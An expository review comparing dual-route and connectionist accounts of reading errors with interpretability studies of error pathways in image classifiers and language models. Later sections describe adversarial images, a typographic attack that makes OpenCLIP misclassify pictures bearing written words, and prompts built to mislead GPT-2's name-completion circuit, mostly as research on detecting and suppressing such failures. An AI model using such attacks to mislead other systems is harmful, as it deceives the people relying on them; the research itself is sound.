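A reader who sounds out "yacht" as "ya-ch-t" can notice that the result is not a word and try again. This check doesn't work for potentiophones, which are words that can become another real word when sounded out. For example, "phase" can come out as "face", "none" as "known" and "move" as "mauve". The reader has no reason to reject the result, and the store of pronunciations may reinforce it. Potentiophones are useful to experimenters because the model predicts one particular wrong word, which few other faults would produce.

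Hebrew has many potentiophones. It leaves out many vowels, doesn't mark stress, and uses several letters for more than one sound, so every Hebrew word can be sounded out in more than one way. Gvion and Friedmann (2016), in *A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia*, used this in a study of 16 Hebrew speakers with anomia (difficulty finding words). Eight had developed it after brain damage, and eight had had it from birth.

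The researchers chose participants who had trouble naming pictures and tested their reading only afterwards. Participants named between 21% and 85% of 100 pictures correctly, while people without a language deficit average about 94% to 99%. But they understood pictures and words well, and most could repeat invented words. Gvion and Friedmann concluded that the deficit was in the phonological output lexicon. Since the lexical reading route also uses that lexicon, they predicted that all the participants would sound words out when reading aloud.

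All 16 did. Twelve of them read a list of 78 potentiophones and made between 10 and 37 surface errors each, meaning pronunciations that the letters allow but that are wrong for the word. A control group of 372 adults averaged 3.7 such errors, and a group of seventh-graders averaged 7.1. Some participants made hardly any other kind of error. For example, TAF, a 49-year-old man, got about 38 words wrong, and 37 of these were surface errors.

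Gvion and Friedmann then tested silent reading. In one test, participants picked the correct spelling from pairs like "shoe" and "shoo". In another, they had to match a word such as "pay" with "buy" and not with "bye". Twelve of the 16 performed normally on both, and TAF made no mistakes. These people recognised and understood written words that they mispronounced. Their lexical route had evidently worked as far as the meaning and broken down on the way to speech, which their errors in reading aloud could not have shown.

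Two Italian patients show why the silent tests matter. Italian spelling doesn't mark the position of the stress in most words. About 80% of three-syllable words have it on the second-last syllable, and readers have to know the exceptions. In *Stress Assignment Errors in Surface Dyslexia*, Folegatti, Pia and colleagues (2015) gave their patients 90 words with the common stress and 90 with the stress one syllable earlier. One patient read 92% of the first group and 76% of the second correctly, and the other read 91% and 67%. Most of the errors moved the stress, usually to the more common position, which resembles the Hebrew pattern. But the Italian patients did no better than chance at telling apart written phrases that sound the same, such as "lago" (lake) and "l'ago" (the needle). Folegatti and colleagues therefore placed the damage at the other end of the route, in the store of spellings.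 The reading errors indicated that the patients were sounding words out, but not which part of the lexical route had failed.

The Hebrew study also gives evidence of what readers do when a route is damaged. Someone with a faulty store of pronunciations could keep using it and garble the right word, as happens when people with anomia try to name a picture, or they could sound the word out instead. Participants whose only deficit was in that store made surface errors and no garbled ones. The five people who produced garbled readings also had damage, according to Gvion and Friedmann, to the short-term store that holds sounds before speech. In network terms, these surface errors look more like wrong-pathway errors than like a faulty version of the right computation.

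The study has some weaknesses. Four of the participants with lifelong anomia were a father and three of his children, and there was no comparison group whose naming trouble had a different origin. According to the model, such people need not regularise. However, half the participants had no brain injury, and the others had injuries in different places, including the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the left temporal lobe. Naming and reading are therefore unlikely to have failed together only because they depend on neighbouring tissue.

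### Regularisation without rules

The triangle model is the main rival. It has no list of words and no rules, only three groups of simple units, for spelling, sound and meaning, joined by connections whose strengths change with experience. According to *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026), every word draws on both the direct pathway from spelling to sound and the one through meaning, but in different proportions. Invented words depend mostly on the direct pathway, and words with unusual pronunciations depend more on meaning. In this model, damage to the direct connections causes phonological dyslexia, and damage to meaning or its connections causes surface dyslexia.

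A network can learn to regularise without having any rules. Bullinaria gave a partly trained reading network extra practice on single words and measured how its error on "tint" changed. Practice on "dint" reduced the error, because both words need the same changes to the connections. Practice on "pint" increased it, and practice on "comb" had little effect. Over a whole vocabulary, practice on regular words reduces the error on other regular words but increases it on irregular words with similar spellings. Regular words therefore end up with a larger safety margin, and the network can take more damage before it misreads them. When the damaged network misreads an irregular word, the nearest alternative is usually the regular pronunciation, so its errors are mostly regularisations, as in human surface dyslexia.

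This weakens the inference from "ya-ch-t" to a separate system of rules, because a single damaged network would make the same error. But Bullinaria found that damaging such a network never produced the opposite pattern, good reading of real words but failure on invented ones. WB's case is therefore evidence against models with one route, but not against the triangle model, which has two.

### Damage in different places, the same mixture of errors

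Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice (1991) modelled deep dyslexia by building a neural network and damaging it. As Plaut and Shallice describe the design, the network learned 40 short words, eight from each of five categories, such as animals and foods. Its 28 input units represented letters and fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 units representing features of meaning such as "has legs" or "found on farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and gradually moved a rough pattern towards the exact meaning of a word.

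After training, the network got every word right. Hinton and Shallice then removed units or connections, or added noise to the connections, at different places and in varying amounts. They counted an output as an answer only if it was close to one word's meaning and clearly closer to that meaning than to any other. An error was visual if the answer and the correct word shared a letter in the same position ("cot" for "cat"), semantic if they belonged to the same category ("dog"), and mixed if both were true ("rat").

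Because these definitions are loose, the error rates have to be compared with chance. Of all possible pairs of different words, 36% were visually similar, 18% were semantically similar and 6.2% were both. A network that picked wrong words at random would therefore make about 30% purely visual errors, 12% purely semantic, 6% mixed and 52% unrelated. Relative to unrelated errors, visual, semantic and mixed errors were all more common than chance after every kind of damage except removing the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units. The network was most robust to that kind of damage.

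Mixed errors need a further check, because some visual errors will happen to fall in the right category and some semantic errors will happen to share a letter. If *V* is the number of purely visual errors and *S* the number of purely semantic ones, the expected number of accidental mixed errors is

*V* × 0.18/0.82 + *S* × 0.36/0.64

With 100 errors of each pure kind, the expected number of mixed errors is about 78. For all but one type of damage, the network made more mixed errors than expected. Similarities in spelling and meaning seem to have combined to produce these errors, as they do in at least some patients.

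The clean-up process can explain this. Words with similar spellings start from similar rough patterns, and the network pulls each pattern towards the nearest meaning. Damage anywhere can shift the boundaries between meanings, so that "cat" is read as "cot" or "dog". Damage close to the letters produced more visual errors, and damage close to the meanings produced more semantic ones, so a large collection of errors gives some evidence of where the damage is. A single error gives very little, since even damage confined to the clean-up system produced visual errors above the chance rate. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports the same combination of errors from an intact network with degraded input, and from healthy people trying to recognise degraded words.

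After damage to the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network still got 75% of food words right but at most 34% in any other category. A neuropsychologist who saw this pattern in a patient could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a separate store for foods. But a second copy of the network, trained from different random starting weights, didn't show the effect.

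### A double dissociation without modules

Some patients read abstract words better than concrete ones, and others show the reverse. A patient called CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while another, PW, read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. By the usual reasoning, these opposite patterns imply that the brain has separate components for the two kinds of word.

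In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced this pattern in a network without such components. The network had 32 letter units, 98 meaning units and 61 sound units, with hidden and clean-up layers of 10 units each, and it learned 40 words. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones. Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly harmed abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly harmed concrete words. Both kinds of word used both parts of the network, but Bullinaria explains that concrete words, with their richer patterns, relied more on the clean-up units, and abstract words relied more on the direct connections.

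Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no hidden layer, only connections from letters to meanings and among the meanings. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each to simulate 100 patients, and removed 10% to 80% of one set of connections at random. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some simulated patients were worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meanings produced only concrete-word deficits.

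These opposite deficits are less impressive than those of KT and WB. Malharin and colleagues measured how far the output was from the correct meaning, not how many words the network got right, and they counted any patient on the other side of the line of equal performance as showing the opposite deficit. Random variation will always produce a few such patients. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this point about another single-route network, where the apparent dissociations were the tails of a bell curve. Clinical reports carry a similar risk because the patients with the most striking contrasts become the best known.

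Bullinaria has a different objection to dissociations in small networks. One hidden unit may supply most of an output, so removing it has large, arbitrary effects. In larger networks, the double dissociations between regular and irregular items disappeared, and only the loss of irregular items before regular ones remained. Even this order reversed when irregular items appeared 20 times as often as regular ones in training. Bullinaria doesn't dismiss Plaut's result, but sees the disagreement as one about what "module" means, because the two damaged places did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. That seems a fair reading, since the dissociation correctly indicated that the network had parts with different jobs, even though a neuropsychologist would have guessed those jobs wrongly.

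### Patients who might decide between the models

Some patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings, are hard for the triangle model to explain. If reading irregular words depends on meaning, people with this disease should begin to regularise them. There is some evidence that they do, but Zoccolotti, De Luca and Marinelli (2021) note in *Interpreting Developmental Surface Dyslexia within a Comorbidity Perspective* that researchers have also reported patients who do not. The dual-route model allows for this because its lexical route links spellings directly to pronunciations. A supporter of the triangle model could answer that these patients had learned the irregular words unusually well through the pathway from spelling to sound, but would need independent evidence of this.

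Plaut and Shallice mention three patients who made semantic errors but few if any visual ones, which is not what one would expect from the 1991 network. But at least two of them seem to have had damage in the store of pronunciations, a stage the network didn't include.

The Hebrew results don't settle the matter, because in the triangle model, damage to the connections from meaning to sound would also impair both naming and the reading of unusual words, and leave comprehension intact. The models differ more clearly about a person who has lost only the link from meanings to pronunciations. Gvion and Friedmann expect such a person to have trouble naming pictures but not to regularise, since the direct link is still there. *Framing effects reveal discrete lexical-semantic and sublexical procedures in reading* (Danelli, Marelli and colleagues, 2015) points out that the triangle model has no separate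 lexical route that bypasses meaning. It should therefore predict at least some regularisation. Such a person is hard to identify without assuming the answer. Gvion and Friedmann say that damage to the link from meanings is often hard to tell from damage to the store of pronunciations, and suggest using regularisation errors to distinguish them. That would be sensible in the clinic if the dual-route model is right, but errors used to make the diagnosis can't also be used to test the model.

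Chater concludes that double dissociation can't, in general, reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that each piece of evidence must be judged on its merits. By that standard, the potentiophone errors are good evidence for a limited claim. Suppose someone misreads "phase". Sounding it out should produce "face", confusing it with a word of related meaning might produce "stage", and misperceiving a letter might produce "phrase". Psychologists had specified the routes before they collected the errors, and the routes predict different wrong answers to the same word. Someone who keeps making the first kind of error is relying on general correspondences between letters and sounds, with too little help from knowledge of the particular word. That description is consistent with both models. By contrast, "rat" resembles "cat" in both spelling and meaning, and damage almost anywhere in Hinton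 and Shallice's network could have produced that error.

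## Recorded and altered paths in image classifiers

A neuropsychologist has to infer which route a reader used from an error such as "ya-ch-t". With an image classifier, researchers can record every neuron's activity while the network makes its mistake. But a large part of the network is active for any picture, so they need a rule for which neurons and connections count as the path. Some rules almost guarantee that when a network mistakes a cat for a dog, the path will look like the one for a dog. More recent work therefore also alters the paths to see whether the answer changes. The networks in these experiments are small or old compared with today's strongest systems.

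### A path for each digit

In *Understanding the Feedforward Artificial Neural Network Model*, Dai, Tan and Zhan (2017) tried to explain confusions between classes by giving each class a path. They trained two networks to read handwritten digits. One was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 600 neurons. The other was convolutional, meaning it slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where the filter's pattern occurs.

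Dai and colleagues computed the paths from the trained weights alone, without pictures. To find the path for "8", they started at the output neuron for "8" and gave each neuron in the layer before it a value equal to the weight connecting the two. They then worked back one layer at a time, ignoring neurons with negative values. Each earlier neuron's value was the sum of its outgoing weights, each multiplied by the value of the neuron it led to. They measured the distance between two classes as the straight-line distance between their lists of values.

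The researchers expected most errors to go to classes whose paths were near that of the true class. To get enough errors, they added random noise to 70,000 pictures of digits. The convolutional network misread 2,909 of these, and 81.23% of the errors went to one of the four classes with the nearest paths. Errors spread evenly over the nine wrong digits would have given 44%. The fully connected network made 1,954 errors, and 80.76% went to the nearest four classes.

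The result for the convolutional network depends heavily on one digit. It answered "8" in 2,239 of its errors, and 1,391 of these were 1s. The path for 8 was only the fourth-nearest to the path for 1, at a distance of 0.949, just ahead of the path for 0 at 0.955. If those two had changed places, the share of errors going to the nearest four would have been 33%, which is below chance. The published counts make it possible to leave out every answer of "8" and calculate the share again:

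| Network | Nearest four, all errors | Nearest four, without "8" | Expected by chance, without "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 81% | 76% | 39% |
| Convolutional | 81% | 35% | 39% |

The paths therefore predicted confusions in the fully connected network, but in the convolutional network they predicted little beyond the popularity of "8". This may be because Dai and colleagues replaced each convolutional filter with the average of its weights. A filter that detects an edge typically has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so its average is close to zero and it contributes almost nothing to the path.

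Even the better result concerns classes rather than individual mistakes. Digits that look alike would probably have similar paths, and the network would confuse them whether the errors came from a wrong pathway or from close competition. Telling these two causes apart would require at least tracing a misread digit through the network.

### Cats, dogs and blocked connections

*Fine Tuning Method by using Knowledge Acquisition from Deep Belief Network* describes misclassification as a signal taking the wrong path. The researchers used a five-layer network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, and listed the neurons that were active for cats labelled "cat", cats labelled "dog", and so on. Cats with either label activated the same neurons in the first two layers. The paths separated from the third layer on, and a cat labelled "dog" ended with the same pattern of active neurons as a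 correctly recognised dog.

The researchers then wrote six rules for blocking connections, covering cats and dogs, cars and trucks, and aeroplanes and ships. Under one rule, the network blocked the path to neuron 301 in the fourth layer if neurons 281, 85 and 0 in the third were all active. With the rules in place, accuracy on the test pictures rose from 92.4% to 98.6%. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers had derived the rules by tracing pictures from the same test set.

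The details fit competition between two answers better than use of a wrong pathway. According to the paper, some of the ambiguous pictures that the network had misclassified activated both the neurons in a rule's condition and the neurons that the rule switched off. If so, the neurons for the right answer were already active, and the rule helped by switching off those for the competing answer.

A wrong pathway would be easier to recognise if each class had its own path. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) described the critical paths of different classes as "almost exclusive from each other". In the higher layers, the researchers kept only the neurons that contributed most to one class, which could be as few as a tenth of the total. They then used the reduced network to decide whether a picture belonged to that class. These networks accepted 98.6% of the pictures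 that did belong and 11.0% of those that didn't. With nine other classes of equal size, about half of the accepted pictures would be of something else. So a class's path can share few neurons with other paths and still respond to many pictures from other classes.

### Finding the critical path of one picture

In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, introduced a way to extract a path for a single picture. They attached a gate to every feature map. The gate is a number, λ, that multiplies the map's output, so a gate of 0 switches the map off and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged. All gates start at 1. A training procedure then adjusts them over 30 steps to make this quantity as small as possible:

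−(sum over all classes *k* of *p*(*k*) log *q*(*k*)) + 0.05 × (sum of all gates)

Here *p*(*k*) is the probability the original network gives class *k*, and *q*(*k*) is the probability with the gates in place. The first term is smallest when the gated network gives the same probabilities as the original. The second term pushes gates towards zero. Wang and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the network's top answer and kept the best remaining one. The maps whose gates are still open form the critical routing path.

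In VGG-16, a widely used classifier with 1,000 classes, the path contained 13.5% of the maps on average. Switching off the most important 1% of the maps on the path, or about 0.13% of all maps, reduced the network's accuracy by 33.84%, so the method had evidently found important parts of the network.

The method has a serious weakness for explaining errors, though, because the gates preserve the network's answer even when it is wrong. If the network classifies a cat as "dog", the method looks for the parts needed to produce "dog". Near the output, these will resemble the parts used for real dogs, whatever caused the error.

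The invented network B shows how this can mislead. Its cat path contributed 3.0 and its dog path 3.4, so it answered "dog" with a probability of 0.60. Suppose we set the gate on the cat path to 0 and the gate on the dog path to 0.12. The contributions become 0 and about 0.4, so the difference between them, and therefore the probabilities, barely change. Because the gates are much smaller, this setting would score better under Wang and colleagues' formula. The extracted path would contain the dog path's components and none of the cat path's, as if this were a wrong-pathway error, even though the cat path was almost as strong as the dog path in the original network.

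### Neurons that the picture never activated

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, raised a different objection to methods like Wang's, which prune the network to find a small part that gives the same answer as the whole. Removing some neurons can switch on others that were inactive in the original network.

Suppose neuron C receives +2 from neuron A and −3 from neuron B. The total is −1, which the network sets to zero, so C is inactive. If we prune B, C receives +2 and becomes active. A and C together might now be enough to produce the original answer. The method would then report a path through C, which was inactive when the network originally classified the picture.

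To show that this can happen on a large scale, Khakzar and colleagues built a pruning method designed to fail. At each step it removed only the least important active neuron. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 pictures until 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of these had been inactive in the original network, compared with about 8% for Wang and colleagues' own method. That method started its gates at 1, and with random starting values its paths drifted much further from the neurons that the picture had activated.

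A small part of a network can reproduce an answer without being the part that produced it. Wang and colleagues seem to have mostly avoided this problem in their published paths, though they did not discuss why their starting values mattered. Khakzar's group recommends choosing neurons by their contribution to the answer in the intact network, since inactive neurons contribute nothing. To check a path, they generated the image that most strongly activated the network when it could use only that path. For a photograph of figs, a path with 2% of the neurons, chosen by contribution, produced recognisable figs. Most of the paths found by pruning produced something like noise, though Wang's original setting was an exception.

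### Tracing contributions backwards

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, had already used contributions to extract what they call effective paths. They start at the output neuron for the class the network chose. Each neuron in the previous layer contributes its activity multiplied by the weight of its connection to the output neuron. They rank these products and keep the fewest that together supply at least half of the output neuron's activity.

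Suppose the output neuron's activity is 10, made up of contributions of 4, 3, 2, 1.5 and −0.5. The two largest add up to 7, which is more than half, so only those two neurons enter the path. The researchers then repeat this step for each of the two neurons, and so on back to the pixels. They combine the paths of all correctly classified training pictures of a class to get the path for that class.

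Effective paths avoid the problem with pruning because an inactive neuron contributes nothing and so can't enter one. But the path still starts from the network's own answer and contains only neurons that supported it. If the network labeled a cat "dog" because a neuron that normally lowers the "dog" score failed to activate, the path would not show that failure.

Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between two class paths as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either. In LeNet, a small network for reading digits, the average overlap was about 0.5, which means that two paths of equal size would share two thirds of their connections. The digit 1 had the most distinctive path, with an average overlap of about 0.35, while the paths for 5 and 8 overlapped by 0.6. These paths are much less exclusive than those in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*.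 Part of the difference may come from the methods. Qiu and colleagues combined the paths of thousands of pictures, which makes each class path larger, and that 2018 study looked only at higher layers.

### Pictures altered to cause an error

Most experiments with recorded paths use adversarial images, which are pictures changed slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. They are convenient because the researcher has each picture before and after the change.

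Qiu and colleagues calculated what share of a picture's effective path lay within the path of the class the network chose. In LeNet, the share was almost always close to 100% for ordinary digits and mostly lower for altered ones. In AlexNet, the share dropped most in the middle layers.

The altered pictures reached the wrong answer by an unusual route, which counts against a simple version of the wrong-pathway account. If an altered picture of a cat had reached the answer "dog" by the usual dog path, its path would have matched that path as well as a real dog's does, and comparing paths could not have revealed the alteration.

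The researchers also traced paths from the class with the second-highest score. For an altered picture, this was often the original class, and the path matched that class's normal path better than an ordinary picture's second path matched the normal path for its second-ranked class. So the altered pictures often still activated much of the path for the correct class, as one would expect in a competition error.

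A simple formula combining the two measurements could often tell altered pictures from ordinary ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.92 and 0.95 for several kinds of alteration in LeNet. The scores were mostly 0.85 to 0.86 in AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 in ResNet-50, a deeper network. But the test compared altered pictures with ordinary pictures in general, not with those the networks had misclassified. The results therefore don't show whether an unaltered picture of a cat that is misclassified as a dog takes an unusual path through the network or the normal path for dogs.

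Wang and colleagues found that the path of an altered picture diverges from the original's in the middle layers and follows typical paths of the wrong class in the late layers. The late-layer match is weak evidence, because their method selects whatever supports the wrong answer. We would also expect the two pictures' paths to agree in the early layers, since the pictures are nearly identical. The layers where the paths separate are more informative, because neither the pictures nor the method determines them in advance.

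### The panda and the monkey

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined one such case in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, recognised a photograph of a panda's head but classified a slightly altered copy as a guenon monkey. The researchers compared the network's paths for the original photograph, the altered copy and an image of a real monkey.

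Cao and colleagues extracted each path by looking for the smallest set of feature maps that preserved the network's answer. This set isn't unique, because a network often has several maps that do nearly the same job. In a smaller network, for example, they found two equally good paths for one picture of a deer, each using a different map that detected the deer's head. Arbitrary choices between such maps make paths look more different than they are, so they added a penalty for differences between the paths they were comparing. The penalty encourages paths to share maps, but it applies equally to the panda and the monkey, so it doesn't by itself explain why the altered panda's path moved from the panda's to the monkey's.

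An expert in adversarial images used the paths to look for the cause. In an early layer, a map that detected boundaries between black and white responded to the outline of the panda's ear in the original but not in the altered copy. A later map that normally responds to a panda's ears or eyes also failed to respond to the altered copy. There, a map for animals' eyes responded to a small patch of noise in the top right corner. Below the noise, a dark strip with a lighter patch on each side looked a little like a monkey's nose and cheeks. The original photograph had the same strip, but the network combined it with the false eye and detected a monkey's face only in the altered copy.

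This account of how a path can leave one class and join another is persuasive, but several choices made such a pattern easier to find. The expert picked the panda from a large set of altered pictures. For comparison, the system selected from ten monkeys the one whose path was most similar to the altered panda's. The expert inferred the cause by tracing contributions; a stronger test would restore the ear detector's activity in the altered copy and check whether the answer returned to "panda".

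Cao and colleagues also measured how often the pattern occurs, counting it only if the altered picture's path moved steadily away from its original class and towards the wrong one through the last eight layers. They compared each altered picture with the most similar picture of the wrong class and found the pattern in 4.2% of comparisons, averaged over 100 classes. Wang and colleagues' extraction method found it in 1.1%. Cao's group took the higher figure as a sign of a better method, which assumes that the pattern is really there. The criterion is strict, since a single layer that breaks the trend rules a picture out, so many other paths may have diverged less steadily, but the steady pattern in the panda picture is evidently unusual.

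It is also unclear how far the panda example applies to natural errors. The altered copy lost evidence for "panda" and gained evidence for "monkey", but someone had chosen the noise to change the answer. Finding both effects is therefore no evidence that they occur together when a network misclassifies an ordinary photograph. The expert's other example, a cannon misclassified as a racket, may be closer to a natural error. The network took streaks on the ground for a racket's net and the gun's mount for the racket's throat. Both features were in the original photograph, and the noise strengthened the network's response to them while blurring the cannon's wheel.

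### A confusion matrix at every layer

*The Confusion Is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called GRAPHIC to find the layer at which a network stops distinguishing two classes, rather than to choose a path. The researchers train a probe on each intermediate layer and build a confusion matrix from its answers. They treat each matrix as a graph with arrows between classes, where an arrow from "cat" to "dog" represents cats labelled "dog", and track how the arrows change from layer to layer and during training.

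This avoids a weakness of the path methods. The probes learn from the true labels, so a layer's confusions don't have to match the network's final answer. If the probe at a middle layer separates cats from dogs well but the network often confuses them, the problem probably arises later. If the probes confuse cats and dogs at every layer, the network may never have computed what distinguishes them. But these results describe whole classes, so they don't show which problem occurred with a particular image of a cat. As with any probe, the network also may not use the information that the probe finds.

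GRAPHIC also turned up errors that may have little to do with pathways. It revealed similarities between the classes "flatfish" and "man", perhaps because people like to be photographed with fish they have caught. A network that answers "man" to such a picture could have recognised the man correctly. Fröhlich and colleagues also found ambiguous labels and confirmed them in a study with people. Researchers should therefore check that an answer was wrong before asking which wrong path the network took.

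### Class circuits and how much they vary

Żukowska and colleagues, whose circuits for "zebra" and other classes were discussed earlier, intervene in the network as they search for the path. Their method, Vi-CD, treats an image transformer as a graph, with attention heads and feed-forward blocks as nodes and the routes between them as edges.

For each class, the researchers tested the connections one at a time, using 128 pictures and their painted-out copies. To switch a connection off, they replaced its signal from the original picture with its signal from the copy. This disrupts the model less than setting the signal to zero, because the replacement comes from a plausible picture.

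A class circuit is stronger evidence than a recording because the researchers have tested whether each connection matters. But testing a zebra circuit only on zebras is incomplete, since a circuit that classified every image as a zebra would pass. Żukowska and colleagues therefore also joined the circuits of two classes and found that the combination could tell the classes apart without further training.

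They also searched directly for circuits that distinguish two classes, using pictures of both. Most of the connections in these circuits also appeared in each class's own circuit. Pictures of two classes can therefore use largely the same connections and get different answers because the signals on those connections differ. The network might misclassify a picture of a cat for the same reason, while still using its normal connections for cats.

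The circuits also varied when the researchers repeated the search with different pictures of the same class. The overlap between two runs, measured in the same way as for Qiu and colleagues' class paths, was between 0.6 and 0.8. At that overlap, two circuits of equal size share 75% to 89% of their connections. In at least nine out of ten runs, 34.5% of the connections appeared, and connections leaving attention heads were the least stable. Żukowska and colleagues think the model has several partly overlapping ways of doing the same job. They also mention that small differences early in a search can lead to larger ones later.

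Any comparison between right and wrong answers has to account for this variation. Two circuits extracted from correctly recognised corgis have an overlap of 0.7, so the same overlap between a circuit from correctly recognised corgis and one from misread corgis would not be evidence of a different pathway. Using more pictures made the circuits more consistent, but there may not be many pictures of a particular mistake. ImageNet's validation set has only about 50 pictures of each class, and a good network will misread few of them in any one way.

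Two features of the method limit what class circuits can explain about natural errors. The method derives the circuits only from correctly classified pictures, so they may not reproduce a model's mistakes. The painted-out copies also keep the background, so the search misses any signal from the background alone. If a model calls a seabird a "ship" because of the water around it, the connections responsible may not be in either class's circuit.

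### Suppressing a misreading caused by text

Żukowska and colleagues' clearest intervention on wrong answers was in OpenCLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of possible classes. Writing in a picture easily misleads such models. If someone puts the word "orange" on a photograph of a church, the model may classify it as "orange".

To find the circuit responsible, the researchers compared pictures with and without an added word. They kept the connections that the model needed in order to give the written word as its answer. For each component in the circuit, they calculated the average difference that the text made to its activity, which gives a direction *v*. When the model classified a new picture, they measured how far the component's activity *h* pointed in that direction. If this amount, *c*, was positive, they subtracted some of it:

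new activity = *h* − α × *c* × *v*

The number α sets the strength of the suppression. The researchers selected 13 words that misled the model effectively. Many words didn't: large writing of "orange" succeeded 56.5% of the time, but "bannister" only 0.5%. They also reported results at the strength that reduced the attack's success by about 90%, so the fall in answers matching the written word was partly a matter of choice. The more informative result is what the model answered instead. These are the figures for large text, with the last row calculated from the other two:

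| Answer | No text | Text added | Text added, circuit suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.0% | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| The written word | – | 39.1% | 2.8% |
| Another wrong answer | 43.0% | 26.2% | 47.2% |

Suppressing the circuit made the model's answers almost the same as they would have been without the text. The model often gave the right answer once the text's influence was removed, so in many of these cases it had still processed the object, and the mistakes were competition errors. Suppressing randomly chosen connections had a much weaker and less consistent effect. When the researchers excluded the circuit from the random choice and suppressed connections only up to the middle layers, strong suppression sometimes made the attack more successful.

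In the same table, suppressing the circuit slightly reduced accuracy on pictures without text, from 57.0% to 55.8%, so it did little to correct the model's other mistakes. The intervention removed one source of interference, which the researchers knew about because they had added it themselves. To correct a natural error, they would first have to find out what was interfering.

In another experiment, OpenCLIP had to match photographs to captions, some of which had been altered by inserting words for weapons or other dangers. It wrongly ranked the altered captions highly in 11.68% of cases. Suppressing the class circuit for "assault rifle", "revolver" or "rifle" reduced this to between 4.9% and 5.7%. But suppressing random connections also reduced it, to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement did not depend on targeting the weapon circuits.

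Żukowska and colleagues also mention in their introduction that deactivating circuits can correct confusions between similar classes. Such an experiment would give direct evidence about natural errors, but the experiments they report use added text and altered captions. The overlap between circuits suggests that correcting natural errors this way would be difficult, because suppressing the circuit for one breed of corgi would also disable many of the connections the model needs to recognise the other.

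### Removing a class and repairing an error

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Róbert Csordás and others looked for weights that a network needs for one class but not for the rest. Their method leaves the trained weights unchanged and learns a mask that keeps some of them and switches off the others. If one class is left out while the mask is learned, training doesn't reward keeping weights that serve only that class. Comparing the confusion matrices before and after masking then shows how the network classifies images of the missing class.

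Removing a class from a classifier deliberately produces errors in which the machinery for the right answer doesn't run. If we removed "cat" and most cats became "dog", we would know that the remaining network treats cats as more like dogs than like any other remaining class. But natural errors could follow the same pattern for a different reason. The intact network still has its weights for cats, and a misread cat may have activated them strongly but produced an even stronger response for "dog". A match between the two networks' confusion matrices would show that both kinds of error reflect the same similarities between classes, but not whether the cat machinery ran in the natural errors.

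Parameter saliency, described by Roman Levin and others in 2022, starts from errors that the network makes by itself. For a misclassified picture, the method calculates how strongly a small change to each weight would affect the size of the error. It averages these effects over each filter and compares each average with that filter's usual value on other pictures. The filters that stand out are the most salient. Levin's group found that adjusting a few salient weights to correct the classification of one picture also corrected others that the network had misclassified for similar reasons.

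This is some of the best evidence that natural errors come in groups with a shared internal basis. If every mistake were an isolated accident, repairing one should rarely help with others. But the repair doesn't identify the type of error. In the earlier invented example, a small change to the right weights could correct network B by either strengthening its response to cats or weakening its response to dogs. The method finds weights that can fix an error efficiently, which may not be the weights that caused it. Comparing the activity of the cat and dog machinery before the repair would help show whether the network had barely recognised the cat, or had recognised it and still answered "dog".

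## Circuit tests: do circuits for right answers reproduce wrong ones?

Class circuits in image models may not reproduce the model's mistakes. To test whether circuits in language models do, Zhang and colleagues ran proposed circuits on prompts that the whole model gets wrong and counted how often a circuit gave the same wrong answer. They studied GPT-2 small in most detail, and the largest model they tested has 8 billion weights, so the results provide little direct evidence about today's strongest systems.

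### A circuit for completing a name

GPT-2 small nearly always prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed a circuit for it with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each at a particular position in the sentence. The main steps are:

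- At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
- At the end of the sentence, subject-inhibiting heads pick up this record and steer later heads away from "John".
- Name-moving heads, also at the end, copy the name they attend to into the output. With "John" inhibited, that is usually "Mary".

The circuit also contains backup name movers and two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

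The researchers tested the circuit with mean ablation, replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences that had three different names and no repeats. They left the feed-forward layers active. The right name's average lead over the wrong one fell from 3.56 logits to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the lead.

The circuit failed a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal had effects on the circuit and on the whole model that differed by up to 87% of the original lead. They also used their knowledge of the circuit to mislead the model. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names were repeated. The model then preferred "John" on 23% of the prompts, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John.

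In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on prompts of this kind and found that it did better than the whole model. With one extra "Mary", the right name led by 2.12 logits in the model and 2.72 in the circuit. With two, the leads were 1.23 and 3.17. In the whole model, one inhibiting head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The ablation used in the test makes the circuit always inhibit "John", the wrong answer, because it erases the information about repetition everywhere except at the second "John".

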